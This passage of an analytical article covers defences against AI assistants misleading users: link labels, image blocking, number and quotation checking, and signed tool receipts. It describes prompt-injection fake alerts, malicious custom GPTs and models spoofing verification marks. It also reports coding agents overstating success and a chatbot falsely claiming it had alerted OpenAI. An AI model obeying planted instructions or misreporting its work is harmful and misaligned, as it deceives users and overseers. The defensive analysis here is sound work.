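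In September 2026, the security company Huntress reported on another campaign, which used custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can customize and publish. Arghire's *Hackers Use ChatGPT Custom GPTs in ClickFix Attacks* (2026) reported that the attackers made these GPTs look like legitimate products. One was called "Plus 5.6", which sounds like an OpenAI model. People could arrive through a sponsored Google result for "ChatGPT", according to The News International's *Report reveals fake ChatGPT model hiding malware* (2026). The chatbot then sent them to a fake security check with instructions to run a Windows command. According to Keverenge's *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (2026), the command could install malware with access to files, the screen, the webcam and the microphone.

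Neither campaign relied on a summary or a planted instruction, but both show that criminals consider a message on ChatGPT's own site worth paying to advertise. In both cases, the browser correctly showed chatgpt.com above the line of death, so a customer who had learned to check the domain would have found nothing wrong.

### Labels on links

Ahmeti wants ChatGPT to display links from a summarised page differently from the assistant's own. The application could keep a copy of the page and compare every address in the answer with those in the copy. The renderer could then print "From the page you summarised, leads to example.net" beside each match. The comparison happens outside the model, so a planted instruction cannot switch the label off.

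The application should also treat any address it cannot trace as unverified. Otherwise an attacker could get a link past the check by telling the model to assemble the address from several pieces, so that the finished link matches nothing on the page. Asking the model to cite its sources does not replace this check. MITRE's *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists citations among the parts of an answer that attackers can manipulate to make it look trustworthy.

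A label shows where a link came from, but people may read it as a judgement on whether the link is safe. The label "From github.com" could reassure someone who doesn't know that anyone can publish there. A summary of a long article might contain a dozen harmless links with the same label, and readers would soon stop noticing it. A fake alert can also give a telephone number instead of a link, and a renderer that labels only links would show the number as ordinary text.

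### Blocking images

If ChatGPT never automatically loaded images from the pages it summarises, the attacker's server would receive no request and the QR code would not appear. According to Embrace The Red, Microsoft generally blocked images in Bing Chat in May 2023, after Rehberger reported that images could leak data. OpenAI added its first check in December 2023. Rehberger later found ways around it. He also found that the Mac and iPhone apps lacked the check, so it did not protect people using them.

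OpenAI now offers a stricter optional setting called Lockdown Mode. When it is on, ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*. The setting also disables several other features and is meant for people with sensitive data. OpenAI also warns that an instruction planted in a saved web page or an uploaded file can still affect an answer. A text-only fake alert could therefore still appear.

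A less drastic measure would be to show a placeholder and load the image only if the user asks. That would stop silent tracking, but a frightened user may well load the image anyway. Ahmeti suggests treating a QR code as the web address it contains. A program on OpenAI's servers could fetch the image, decode it and show the destination as a labelled link, which would restore most of the browser's checks. An attacker could still try to build a QR code out of solid block characters, which need no image, although the model would have to copy them accurately.

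### A separate place for real alerts

ChatGPT already displays some information where the model cannot write. When Lockdown Mode is on, the web version shows a label in the composer, the box where the user types. OpenAI could reserve a space beside it for account alerts and fill it from its sign-in records. The space should show "No account alerts" when there are none, so that the true statement would be on the screen alongside any fake alert in the answer. Ye, Smith and Anthony asked for the same thing from browsers in 2005.

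Users would still have to look at the space, and the browser studies give little reason to expect that they would. An attacker who knew about the space could also explain away the contradiction, for instance by adding that new alerts take an hour to appear. Screen room is also limited, since Firefox shows the chatbot in a narrow sidebar and phones have even less room.

OpenAI uses consistent wording and a consistent icon, a shield with an exclamation mark, for its "Elevated Risk" label, but puts the label wherever suits each feature. This is sensible for explaining a setting to someone about to change it. But it does not teach users that genuine warnings appear in one particular spot, and a planted image could easily include a similar shield.

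### No account alerts in the conversation

OpenAI could also promise never to put ChatGPT account alerts in a conversation. Anyone who knew the rule could dismiss Permiso's fake alert without examining the link or looking elsewhere on the screen. The rule needs very little engineering, and a line of fixed text under the message box could remind people of it.

The company would have to keep its promise never to put real alerts in conversations, and keep it in every product. xAI published one real statement through Grok's account, which made the account a less reliable guide to whether a post came from the company or the model. A single genuine alert in a ChatGPT conversation would do similar damage. Some current design advice conflicts with the promise, such as the Cloudscape example that puts an "Access denied" notice among the chat messages. The promise also wouldn't protect people who had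 never read it.

A rule about ChatGPT accounts does not cover alerts from other organizations. The bank customer's assistant still has to be able to tell her that her bank has emailed her about a blocked card. It could name the email as the source, leave out any link or phone number, and suggest that she open the bank's own app, which is good advice whether or not the email is genuine.

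## Numbers and quotations checked before display

OpenAI could keep account alerts out of its conversations, but a bank assistant built to answer questions about balances has to state them. A customer who asks whether she can pay Friday's rent wants an answer that includes a number. The model can write that answer, and a program can check the number before she sees it.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes such a check in detail. Aivin Solatorio works at the World Bank, whose economic statistics people increasingly look up through chatbots. PCN has the renderer decide which numbers get a verified mark, rather than trying to stop the model from miscopying figures.

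### The record and the tag

When a user asks a question, the application fetches data from a source such as a statistics database or a bank ledger. Each value arrives in a record that Solatorio calls a *claim*, although it holds the official figure rather than a claim by the model. The record has an identifier, an indicator (the quantity measured), an entity (such as a country or an account), a time, a value, a unit, and other details such as the dataset version. In the paper's main example, record "clm_7ef6" contains the Philippines' GDP growth in 2024, which was 5.7%.

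The model receives this record with an instruction to put a tag around every number it takes from the data. The tag includes the record's identifier, so a correct answer would contain `<claim id="clm_7ef6">5.7</claim>`. A program called the verifier uses the identifier to look up the record, converts the model's number to the record's unit if necessary, and compares the two values. The user sees the sentence without the tag.

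There are three possible results. A tagged number that matches its record is *verified*, and the renderer adds a mark and shows the record's details when the user points at it. A tagged number that does not match is *flagged* with a warning. A number without a tag is *bare*, and the renderer displays it without a mark. Even a correct 5.7 goes unmarked if it is bare, because the verifier can't tell which record it came from.

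### When 6 matches 5.7

In PCN, "matches" can mean four things. Here r is the recorded value and n is the number the model wrote, both in the same unit.

- **Exact:** n = r.
- **Rounded:** round(n, d) = round(r, d), where d is the number of decimal places.
- **Alias:** n × s = r for some permitted scale s, such as 1,000 for "K" or "thousand".
- **Tolerance:** n lies between r − m and r + m, where the margin m is the larger of a fixed amount δ and a share ρ of the recorded value's size. The tag must also contain a word such as "about".

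The table applies these rules to the Philippine figure of 5.7. The last column assumes a 5% tolerance and the word "about", which allows anything from 5.415 to 5.985.

| Model's number | Exact | One decimal place | Whole number | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | match | match | match | match |
| 5.69 | no | match | match | match |
| 5.49 | no | no | no | match |
| 6 | no | no | match | no |
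| 6.4 | no | no | match | no |

The whole-number column is a problem because its rule rounds both numbers before comparing them, so anything from 5.5 up to just below 6.5 matches 5.7. The rule verifies 6.4, which is 0.7 too high, but rejects 5.49, which is only 0.21 too low. Solatorio's introduction gives a model reporting 6% growth instead of 5.7% as an example of a numerical error, but the whole-number rule a few pages later verifies the same 6.

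The exact rule can be too strict. In the paper's demonstration, the database returned 5.69201612823412 and the model sensibly wrote 5.69%, which triggered a warning. A better rule would round only the recorded value and require the model to write exactly that result, so n = round(r, d). With whole numbers, it would accept 6 and reject 6.4. With two decimal places, it would accept 5.69. A bank would want this small change to the formula.

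The alias rule has a similar gap. As written, it does not require the scale to appear on the screen, so a displayed "5" could match a record of 5,000 if the model left out the word "thousand". Tolerance can also mislead. With a margin of 1%, the customer's £1,204.50 matches "about £1,200", as it should, but it also matches "about £1,215". If her rent is £1,210, she could see "about £1,215" marked as verified and wrongly conclude that she can pay it.

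An application can permit several rules at once, and a number passes if it satisfies any of them, so adding the exact rule to whole-number rounding does not make the check stricter. The tag can also name a rule, which would be unwise if the model could choose the loosest one. In the World Bank's post for general readers, *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers*, the rule comes with the data instead. Solatorio suggests that a provider of drug doses might require exact equality, while a statistics agency might allow one decimal place for growth rates. This seems right, since the people who publish a figure usually know how much rounding is acceptable.

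### What the theorems cover

Solatorio gives short proofs of several properties. *Soundness* means that a number with the verified label always matches some record under the rule in force. *Fail-closed* means that the verifier treats a number as unverified if it has no tag, points to a record that doesn't exist, or fails the comparison. He also proves that a properly tagged, matching number always gets the label, and that tightening the rule can remove labels but never add any.

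The proofs are only a sentence or two long because the results follow almost directly from the verifier's definition. The results are useful as a specification for programmers, but soundness depends on what the rule counts as a match, so marking 6.4 as verified does not violate the theorem if the rule accepts it as a match.

Soundness also depends on where the records came from. The paper's sample program accepts any record with an identifier from any tool result in the conversation. Suppose the bank's assistant also uses an outside budgeting tool that returns an out-of-date balance in the expected format. The model could copy that balance, tag it correctly and receive a mark. In the published software, developers instead register a separate reader for each named tool, according to the documentation reproduced in Pkg Stats' *@pcn-js/core*. The bank could therefore accept balances only from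 its ledger. Solatorio also suggests digitally signing records to guard against tampering.

### A tick that anyone can type

The spoofing theorem is the most relevant to chat windows. It holds that if the renderer works out the label itself, a model cannot change the label by writing a tick, the word "verified" or web page code. The theorem applies to the label inside the program. The World Bank's *The problem PCN addresses*, the project's home page, states the theorem as "models cannot self-award trust".

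The World Bank post marks verified numbers with a tick and flagged ones with a warning sign, but a model can also type a tick itself. If it writes "Available balance: £9,204.50 ✓" without a tag, the verifier correctly adds no mark, yet the customer still sees a tick and can't tell that the verifier didn't add it.

Removing ticks from the model's text would help only a little, because many characters look similar, including heavy ticks, ticked boxes and the square root sign. A safer approach is to give the real mark a form that the model's text cannot take, such as a coloured box around the number, which the chat's formatting does not allow. Clicking the box could open the ledger entry in a panel outside the message bubble. The panel could also display a count, such as "1 of 2 numbers in this answer matches the ledger", to show the customer that a typed tick had not come from the bank's check.

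The way a programmer adds the mark also affects whether the model can imitate it. The paper's sample program inserts the mark as web page code beside the number. It first removes any marks the model wrote inside the tag, but it does not look for them elsewhere. If the application displays web page code written by the model, the model could put an identical badge beside a bare number. The documentation that Pkg Stats reproduces recommends that chat applications use separate screen components instead of inserted code. That would prevent this, as long as the application also displays any code in the model's text as plain characters.

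### The right number in the wrong sentence

A model could also write, "In 2023 the Philippine economy grew by 5.7%," and tag the number with the record for 2024. The verifier would still mark the number as verified, because the formulas compare only values. It would also mark the 5.7 in "the economy shrank by 5.7%". The paper's demonstration contains a milder example. The model wrote that growth in 2024 "is projected to be 5.69%", although nothing in the data it had received described the figure as a projection. The verifier flagged the number because it was missing decimals, but it could not check the word "projected".

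Solatorio acknowledges that PCN does not check the reasoning around a number. The record's details give the correct year, but the user has to point at the number to see them. Few people opened the panel with a site's details in Chrome, and phones have no pointer. The renderer could print the details beside the number, as in "5.7% (Philippines, 2024)". A reader might then notice that the sentence wrongly says 2023.

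A program can also check more than the value. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tests a checker for explanations of credit card recommendations. An ordinary optimisation program chooses the cards, and a model explains the choice in a series of short statements. For each statement, the model lists the evidence, names and numbers it used, and the checker checks the list. The checker also requires suitable evidence for each type of statement. For example, a statement that one card beats another on restaurant spending must cite the record that compares cards in that category.

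Across 150 explanations, only one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's statements failed the number check after the model had one chance to correct its work. But 841 statements cited the wrong type of evidence, and only 54.3% of all statements passed every check. Many of the rejected statements may have been true, because a statement can be right even if it cites the wrong type of evidence. The program deletes every statement that fails a check, so a bank that used it this strictly would lose nearly half of its assistant's statements.

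The number check was also weaker than PCN's in that it passed any number found anywhere in the evidence, so one card's annual fee could pass as another card's reward. But it was too strict about formatting, and rejected 2400.0 when the evidence contained 2400.00. Three people reviewed a sample of statements, and all three accepted four that the program had rejected, mostly for differences like this.

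More worryingly, the program checks only what the model lists. In one case, the model left the lists of names and numbers empty, so the program had nothing to compare and passed a statement that all three reviewers rejected. PCN shows a bare number without a mark, but if an application labels a whole statement "verified", the label also covers any number the model did not list. Gupta warns developers not to present the label as a guarantee that the whole text is accurate.

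### Filling in a value

PCN checks digits that the model has written. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method, SymGen, in which the model does not have to write the digits. It writes the name of a data field wherever a value belongs, and a program replaces each name with the value. In the bank's case, the model would write something like "You have [current account: available], enough to cover Friday's rent," and the program would replace the bracketed name with £1,204.50. If the model names a field that does not exist, the user sees the word "undefined", which looks bad but is unlikely to mislead anyone.

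SymGen needs no matching rule because the model never copies the digits, but the model can still choose the wrong field. To measure how often this happened, three of the researchers checked the references in descriptions of basketball games, a difficult case because the same number can appear many times in a table of statistics. The references were correct 99.77% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 99.52% with GPT-4. A simple program that searched the table for each value in the finished text was right only 35% and 46% of the time. If three players scored 12 points, a search for "12" cannot show which player the sentence is about. This is a good reason for PCN to require tags instead of matching numbers to records afterwards.

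Writing field names made some answers worse. On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5 gave acceptable answers to 30 when it wrote normally and 21 when it wrote field names. GPT-4 dropped from 30 to 28, or to 29 when it first wrote the answer normally and then converted it. Both models are old, and current ones would probably handle the format better.

SymGen can also do arithmetic. A model can write an instruction to subtract the rent from the balance, and the program calculates the result. PCN covers only values that appear in a record, and Solatorio leaves sums and ratios for future work. For now, PCN would show the figure in "You will have £254.50 left after rent" without a verification mark, even if it were the number the customer most wanted.

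### Faster, more confident and no more accurate

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also tested whether the references helped people. They recruited 60 participants through Prolific, a website for research studies, and asked each to compare four basketball summaries with a table of statistics. In two of the summaries, participants could move the cursor over a number to see which field it came from. The other two were plain text. Some summaries contained an error, and participants earned a bonus for correct answers.

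With the references, people took 20% less time on average and found the task 14% easier. They were also 5% more confident in their answers, but they were no better at spotting errors.

The researchers had created each error by replacing one reference with another whose value was within two of the original, so every wrong number was a real number from the table in the wrong sentence. If the same summaries had carried PCN tags for the substituted fields, each error would have received a verified mark. Participants could use the cursor to see the field's name, which was enough to catch the mistake, but this did not improve their accuracy. This is one small study with basketball scores, but it gives some reason to worry that marks make people feel surer than they should.

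### Checking and filling in together

A PCN tag identifies the record, so when the renderer finds a mismatch, it already has the right value and could replace the model's number. Solatorio mentions correction as an option alongside blocking and flagging. But a wrong number can be a sign that the rest of the sentence is wrong too. Suppose the model misreads the customer's balance of £1,204.50 and writes, "You have £12,045.00, enough for the rent and the new car." If the renderer quietly corrects the balance, she will read that £1,204.50 is enough for the rent and the new car.

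SymGen could produce the same sentence, because the model reads the data before it writes and can misread it. The wrong digits would never appear in the model's output, so the program could not detect the mistake. PCN has the advantage of leaving evidence of such mistakes.

A bank could combine the two designs. The model would write both the field name and a value for that field. If the value matches the ledger, the renderer prints the ledger's value in the ledger's format, with no need for loose rounding rules. If it doesn't match, the application discards the sentence and shows the balance in a plain box. The customer then gets no answer about the car, which is better than a wrong one.

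A SymGen model can still type digits directly instead of using a reference, and a PCN model can still leave out the tag. An application can detect both with a simple search for digits outside the references or tags, though the search would also find dates, house numbers and phrases such as "24/7".

### Quotations that never pass through the model

A quotation can be filled in or checked in the same way. *Deterministic Quoting*, by Matt Yeung and two colleagues at the medical device design company Invetech, describes a program that fills quotations in. The program divides documents into paragraphs and gives each a reference, such as the document's title and section number. The model receives the relevant paragraphs with their references and writes an answer with quotations. The program then discards the model's version of each quotation and uses the reference to copy the original paragraph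 from the database into a blue box. If the reference does not exist, the program treats the quotation as invalid.

The text in the blue box does not pass through the model, so the model cannot change it. In a test with 60 questions, the boxes contained no invented text. Invented statements outside the boxes fell from 12% to 2%, which would be a drop from roughly seven cases to one. Invetech calls these results preliminary, and the model can still pick an irrelevant paragraph or write something false beside a genuine one. The company reports that users intuitively understood the difference between the box and the rest of the answer, but does not explain how it found this out.

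As with Apple's italics, the software adds the blue background, and the model cannot generate it. Moving the text is also easier to explain to users than a matching rule.

The model in Invetech's basic design still writes out each quotation, which the program then discards. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by numbering the lines of medical guidelines and asking the model only for line numbers. A program then assembled the answer from those lines. In tests on guidelines from a London hospital, a trust in Somerset and the national health body NICE, this worked better than asking models to copy the relevant sentences, and the answers contained up to 95% of the medical terms in the reference answers.

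The main remaining risk was omission. When told to select the smallest safe set of sentences, models included less irrelevant text but systematically omitted material that belonged in the answers. Air Canada's chatbot could have misled its customer using only genuine quotations, by leaving out the line that ruled out claims after travel.

### Genuine quotations that prove too little

Alternatively, the model can write the quotation and a program can then search for it in the source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14 models and 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines. They instructed the models to follow every medical statement with a word-for-word quotation. A program checked whether the quotation appeared in the cited section, and another model judged whether it supported the statement.

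Most models copied quotations accurately. Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its statements, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. In most of the failures, the quotation supported part of the statement but left out some detail. A search of the same guideline sections for better quotations found full support for 85.1% of Claude Opus 5's statements, so the evidence was usually available but the model had not quoted enough of it.

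A reader who sees quotation marks and a green tick may not notice that the quotation covers the drug but not the dose. The check also allowed small formatting differences and an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. An ellipsis is reasonable in a long sentence, but a model could use one to leave out an exception that begins with "unless". A bank that quotes its own terms and conditions would do better to copy whole clauses from the source.

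### PCN at the World Bank

The World Bank has built PCN into an open-source application as an optional check, as described in its *Data AI Chatbot*. The Bank's own version, Data360 Chat, answers questions about its development statistics and displays badges beside numbers. The user guide, *Data analysis (Data360)*, describes only two states. "Verified" means that the number matches data a tool returned, and "unverified" means that the model generated it without such a match. The guide does not explain how to distinguish a number that failed the check from one that the model did not tag.

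The guide sensibly warns that PCN "is not legal or audit sign-off" and does not replace the reader's judgement. The application's front page is less cautiously worded: "No more guessing whether a statistic is “real.”" Solatorio had worried that users might take a badge on one number as a guarantee of the whole answer. The badge might even make unmarked text nearby seem more trustworthy, though that would need to be tested on readers. His paper lists research on how people respond to the marks as future work, and the World Bank does not appear to have published any since.

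The World Bank also does not seem to have published how many numbers the model tags. Solatorio reports that early experiments gave "reasonable recall", without a figure. According to the World Bank's *FAQ*, the model may treat a question as general knowledge and answer without using the data tools. It then has nothing to tag, so every number in the answer is unverified.

PCN's slogan is that the absence of a mark communicates uncertainty, but this depends on how reliably the model uses tags. Suppose a model writes 100 numbers, five of them wrong, and tags 80 regardless of whether they are right. On average, the verifier marks 76 correct numbers and flags four wrong ones. One of the 20 untagged numbers is wrong, so an unmarked number has a 5% chance of being wrong, the same as any number had before the check. Users who noticed missing marks at all would soon learn that they usually meant nothing,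 as they could with missing company names in browsers.

A bank has some advantages in using PCN because it can limit the assistant to a few kinds of number, test the tagging on thousands of typical questions before launch, and hold back any answer with an untagged amount of money. It would still need a record of the assistant's tool use to show that a transfer took place, because PCN can match "£300" to a payment request that never went through.

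Solatorio also expects some institutions to hesitate, since a verified mark ties a number to the organisation that supplied it and may make that organisation responsible for errors. This matters less for a bank that checks its assistant against its own ledger, because under the reasoning in the Air Canada case the bank would probably be responsible for the unmarked numbers too.

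## Signed records of what an AI agent did

To show that a transfer took place, a bank needs a program other than the model to record the tool call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) calls such a record a *tool receipt* and describes NabaOS, a system that writes one for every call and compares the model's answer with it. The *runtime* writes the receipts. It is the ordinary program that sends text to the model and carries out the tool calls the model requests. NabaOS is meant for personal agents, which search a user's email, manage her calendar or handle her money. There would have been no receipt to support ChatGPT's false claim that it had alerted OpenAI.

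### Three emails from Alice

In Basu's example, a user asks her agent to check her email for messages from Alice. The process has six stages:

1. The user types her request.
2. The runtime searches the mailbox and writes a receipt. This holds an identifier, the tool's name, the time, hashes of the search terms and of the raw result, the number of results (three), and a few extracted facts, such as the sender and the subject line "Deadline update". The runtime adds an HMAC, using a key that the model never receives.
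3. The runtime sends the model the request, the search result and the receipt's identifier. It also tells the model to label each claim in its answer by the kind of evidence behind it.
4. The model writes the answer, then lists its claims with their labels and the receipts they rely on.
5. A checking program looks up each receipt, tests its HMAC and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts.
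6. The user sees the answer with a trust level beside each claim or paragraph.

Suppose the model adds that it has checked her calendar, and cites a receipt that the runtime never wrote. The lookup finds no such receipt, so the program flags the claim. "Alice sent you five emails" fails because the receipt records three. "I found no emails from Alice" fails too, because a claim that nothing was found passes only if the cited search returned zero results.

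The program would not catch a badly chosen search. If the model searches for "Alicia" and finds nothing, the receipt correctly records zero results, and the program accepts the claim that there are no emails. The receipt stores only a hash of the search terms, so someone reading it could not spot the mistake either. Printing the terms beside the answer ("Searched for: Alicia. 0 results") would give the user a chance to notice it.

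### Six kinds of claim

Basu borrows the labels from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified knowledge by how a person comes to have it.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct output | "Alice sent you 3 emails" | The receipt holds the same count or fact |
| Inference | "Alice seems worried about the deadline" | The emails behind the inference exist |
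| Comparison | "Alice writes more often than Bob" | The comparison is valid |
| Outside source | "Reuters expects interest rates to rise" | The agent fetched a Reuters page |
| Absence | "No emails matched your search" | The search returned zero results |
| Ungrounded | Any claim without tool evidence | Nothing, so the program flags it |

Only the checks on direct output and absence test the claim itself. An inference passes if its premises exist, so "Alice seems worried" and "Alice seems delighted" would both pass if Alice had written. The check on outside sources confirms that the agent opened a page, but not that the page supports the claim. Basu does not explain how a program would judge a comparison.

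The user sees one of five trust levels: Fully Verified, Mostly Verified, Partial, Unreliable or Ungrounded. Basu prefers these to a yes-or-no mark because some claims, such as "Alice seems stressed", are inferences. A tick would be wrong because the claim is not in the search result, but rejecting it might discard a sensible inference. A medical agent might report a blood pressure of 120/80 and add that this suggests a low risk of heart disease. The patient should see both statements and know that only the first is a measurement. How much inference is acceptable also depends on the task, so an operator can set the runtime to block doubtful answers about trading but only add a warning to doubtful email summaries.

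This is a good argument for telling users what kind of evidence a claim has, but a weaker one for the five levels, which turn the kinds of evidence into something like a score. A user who sees "Inferred from Alice's emails" knows where to look, but can't learn that from "Partial". The order of the levels is also confusing. In Basu's evaluation, Ungrounded claims were right 71.2% of the time and Unreliable ones only 23.4%, presumably because an Unreliable claim conflicts with the evidence while an Ungrounded one has none. A user who assumed Ungrounded was the lowest level would trust the less accurate claims more.

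### What the HMAC protects

With K as the secret key, Basu gives the signature as

HMAC(K, identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | time).

Basu's signature formula leaves out the result count and the extracted facts, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could change the count from three emails to five, and the HMAC check would still pass. The output hash would expose the change only if the runtime had kept the raw search result and counted again. Adding the two missing fields to the formula would fix this.

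The model cannot edit stored receipts, even without the HMAC. Checking its claims against a plain database that it cannot write to would catch invented calls, wrong counts and false reports of "nothing found" just as well. The HMAC protects against tampering by people or programs that can access the storage but not the key, which is useful but has little to do with hallucination.

ZeroClaw Labs' *Tool Receipts* documents an agent runtime based on Basu's design. Each receipt's HMAC covers the tool's name, its arguments, the whole result and the time, and the runtime puts the receipt into the text that the model reads. The model can copy a receipt into its answer but cannot make a valid new one.

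ZeroClaw can also print receipts under a reply. In its example, a reply about the weather in Istanbul has a line under it reading "weather:" and a long string of letters and digits. If the model also prints its own copy, the user sees two blocks of receipts. The user can't check either, because only the runtime has the key. The receipt covers what the tool returned, not what the model wrote, so it would still be valid if the model had written 26°C instead of 16°C. The key disappears whenever the software restarts, and nobody can check the old receipts after that.

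### Labels that the model supplies

Basu's checks depend partly on the model labelling its own claims. About 92% of Claude's answers included the labels, compared with 88% for GPT-4 and 85% for models with downloadable weights. The program treats an answer without labels as entirely ungrounded. This is cautious, but users of the models with downloadable weights would see the warning on roughly one answer in seven, whether or not anything was wrong.

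A model can also label an inference as direct output. The program then has to compare the wording with the recorded facts, which is less reliable. Basu argues that the program can still detect invented tool calls without labels, because the receipt identifier does not exist. But the model supplies the identifier along with the label. If it leaves out both, the program would first have to work out that a sentence such as "I've checked your calendar" describes a tool call.

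*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) leaves less of this to the model. The runtime records exactly where a claim appears in the answer, which passage of which version of a source it relies on, and the steps that led up to it, then computes one hash over all of these. If someone attaches a genuine receipt to a different claim, the hash no longer matches. The check detected 1,275 of 1,280 such substitutions. An ordinary citation with a separate activity log detected only 18% of swapped claims.

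Even a claim with the right receipt can misrepresent its source. Hu and colleagues also ran a support test that accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the source passage. For example, the claim "The transfer is not pending" would pass if the source passage were "The transfer is pending". All 16 of their deliberately misleading claims passed the support test, although the integrity check rejected all 144 receipts with structural tampering. They report the two results separately, and a bank should too.

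### Who signs the receipt

*Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), an individual's proposal on the website of the IETF, the internet standards body, uses digital signatures instead of HMACs so that customers can check receipts themselves, even offline. But a bank could still sign a false receipt. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) makes this objection to AI companies' receipts for their own work, calling a signed receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

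*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving a request should sign the receipt. Suppose a customer's independent assistant asks her bank to make a transfer. The bank signs a record of the request and its outcome, encrypts it so that only she can read it, and adds it to a public log that nobody can alter undetected. The company running the assistant never holds the bank's key, so it can't forge a record of a transfer. Figuera compares this to Apple's Find My network, in which passing iPhones report a lost item's location.

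Figuera acknowledges several limits. If an agent never contacts the bank, there is no receipt, and the customer has to notice that it is missing. A service could also collude with the operator. Services have little reason to adopt the scheme today. The basic receipt contains hashes of the request and the result, so it would not show the amount unless the bank added it. The method would add little for a bank's own assistant, because the bank is both operator and service. A receipt from either party also doesn't show whether the customer wanted the transfer, which only her own signature could establish.

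### The constructed test

Basu built 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish to evaluate NabaOS. Of these, 600 were clean and 1,200 contained an inserted error, with 200 for each type of error. To create a wrong count, for example, Basu changed "3 emails" to "5 emails".

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 94.2% |
| False "nothing found" | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
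| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% |
| Invented source | 78.4% |

Basu reports that the check detected 91% of errors overall and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean answers. It took less than 15 milliseconds. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging any differences detected only 45% of the errors and added several seconds. Claims marked Fully Verified were right 98.7% of the time, and Basu attributes most of the remaining errors to tools that returned wrong data.

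The six types are equally common, so the overall rate should be their average, about 87%, rather than the reported 91%. With 200 scenarios per type, a rate of 94.2% would mean 188.4 detections, which is impossible in a single run. Averaging over several runs could explain the fraction, but not the discrepancy in the overall rate. It is also unclear why the system missed nearly 6% of the invented calls, since each cited a nonexistent identifier that a lookup should have caught.

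A tester who inserts errors knows exactly what is wrong with each answer, so the test can show whether a checker recognises a given mistake and whether it does so equally well in different languages. Detection ranged from 88.7% in Mandarin to 92.8% in English. But the tester also chooses how common the errors are. Two-thirds of Basu's scenarios contained an error. If only 50 of 1,000 real answers did, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 46 correct warnings and 38 false ones.

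Nor can inserted errors show what kinds of mistake models make by themselves. Basu accepts this, and describes the benchmark as a first step.

### False reports with genuine receipts

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined naturally occurring mistakes in 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. It also classified 339 claims that agents had conceded were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Only 3.2% gave a wrong quantity and 3.8% misreported an action, the errors that receipts catch most easily.

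In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the proposed change the user was waiting for had not been updated. Every step the agent took had happened and would have had a valid receipt, but the report was false because the agent had not uploaded the work to the right place.

Overstated success may be less common in email searches than in programming, and the 339 claims include only problems that a user noticed. Still, a bank's assistant could easily make the same mistake, for instance by reporting a bill as paid when it has only submitted the payment.

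*AgentSWE* (2026), a test of how well coding agents build other agents, found a similar pattern. In all nine reports that conflicted with the record, the agent had claimed that the work was complete, while none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. An operator who can check only some claims should therefore check claims of success first.

Receipts do help when the agent has skipped a necessary step. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files. The paper suggests that the interface mark any claim about an outcome that no logged action verified. This would require a list of the actions needed to verify each kind of claim. For a bank with a few dozen kinds of transaction, someone could write that list by hand.

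For more varied work, another model could compare the report with the log, but the results depend heavily on how this is done. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small Claude model, which judged 67% of a sample of 99 claims to be supported, while a person reading the same logs accepted only 36%. GPT-6 Astra caught 87% of the unfaithful claims when Yang and colleagues gave it a procedure based on the errors they had found, and 60% when they simply asked it to find such claims. Even the more accurate check produces model output, so a bank should not display its verdict under the same mark as a match with the ledger.

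### Proof that the model ran correctly

The title of Basu's paper contrasts receipts with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. For a language model, the statement is that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. In the method that Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the provider first publishes a short fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so that it cannot change them later. The provider then expresses the calculation as a very large set of equations and proves that it knows intermediate values that satisfy them all. The user can check the proof in seconds without seeing the weights.

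A proof like this would show whether a company had secretly answered with a smaller, cheaper model than the one it advertised, which a tool receipt cannot show. But the proof would still be valid if the advertised model miscopied a balance from the ledger, because it only verifies that the provider ran the model correctly. Comparing the answer with the receipt would catch that error.

Neither method catches a wrong balance in the ledger itself. The receipt records whatever the tool returned, and the proof doesn't check whether the model's input is true. Song explicitly excludes the truth of outside tools' results from FlashProve-Next's guarantee.

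Basu's other objection is that these proofs take minutes per query, which was true of the early systems. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured one of them, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a model with seven billion weights. But Xia and colleagues list a newer system that handles 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-weight model on a single graphics processor, so a 200-token answer would take about four seconds. Speed is becoming a weaker reason to prefer receipts. The better reason is that users of a personal assistant mostly want to know whether its answer is right.

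### What people do with logs and levels

Basu calls the trust levels well calibrated because claims at higher levels were correct more often: 98.7% for Fully Verified, 94.2% for Mostly Verified and 82.5% for Partial. Basu did not test the levels on users, so these figures do not show that people adjust their behaviour to match.

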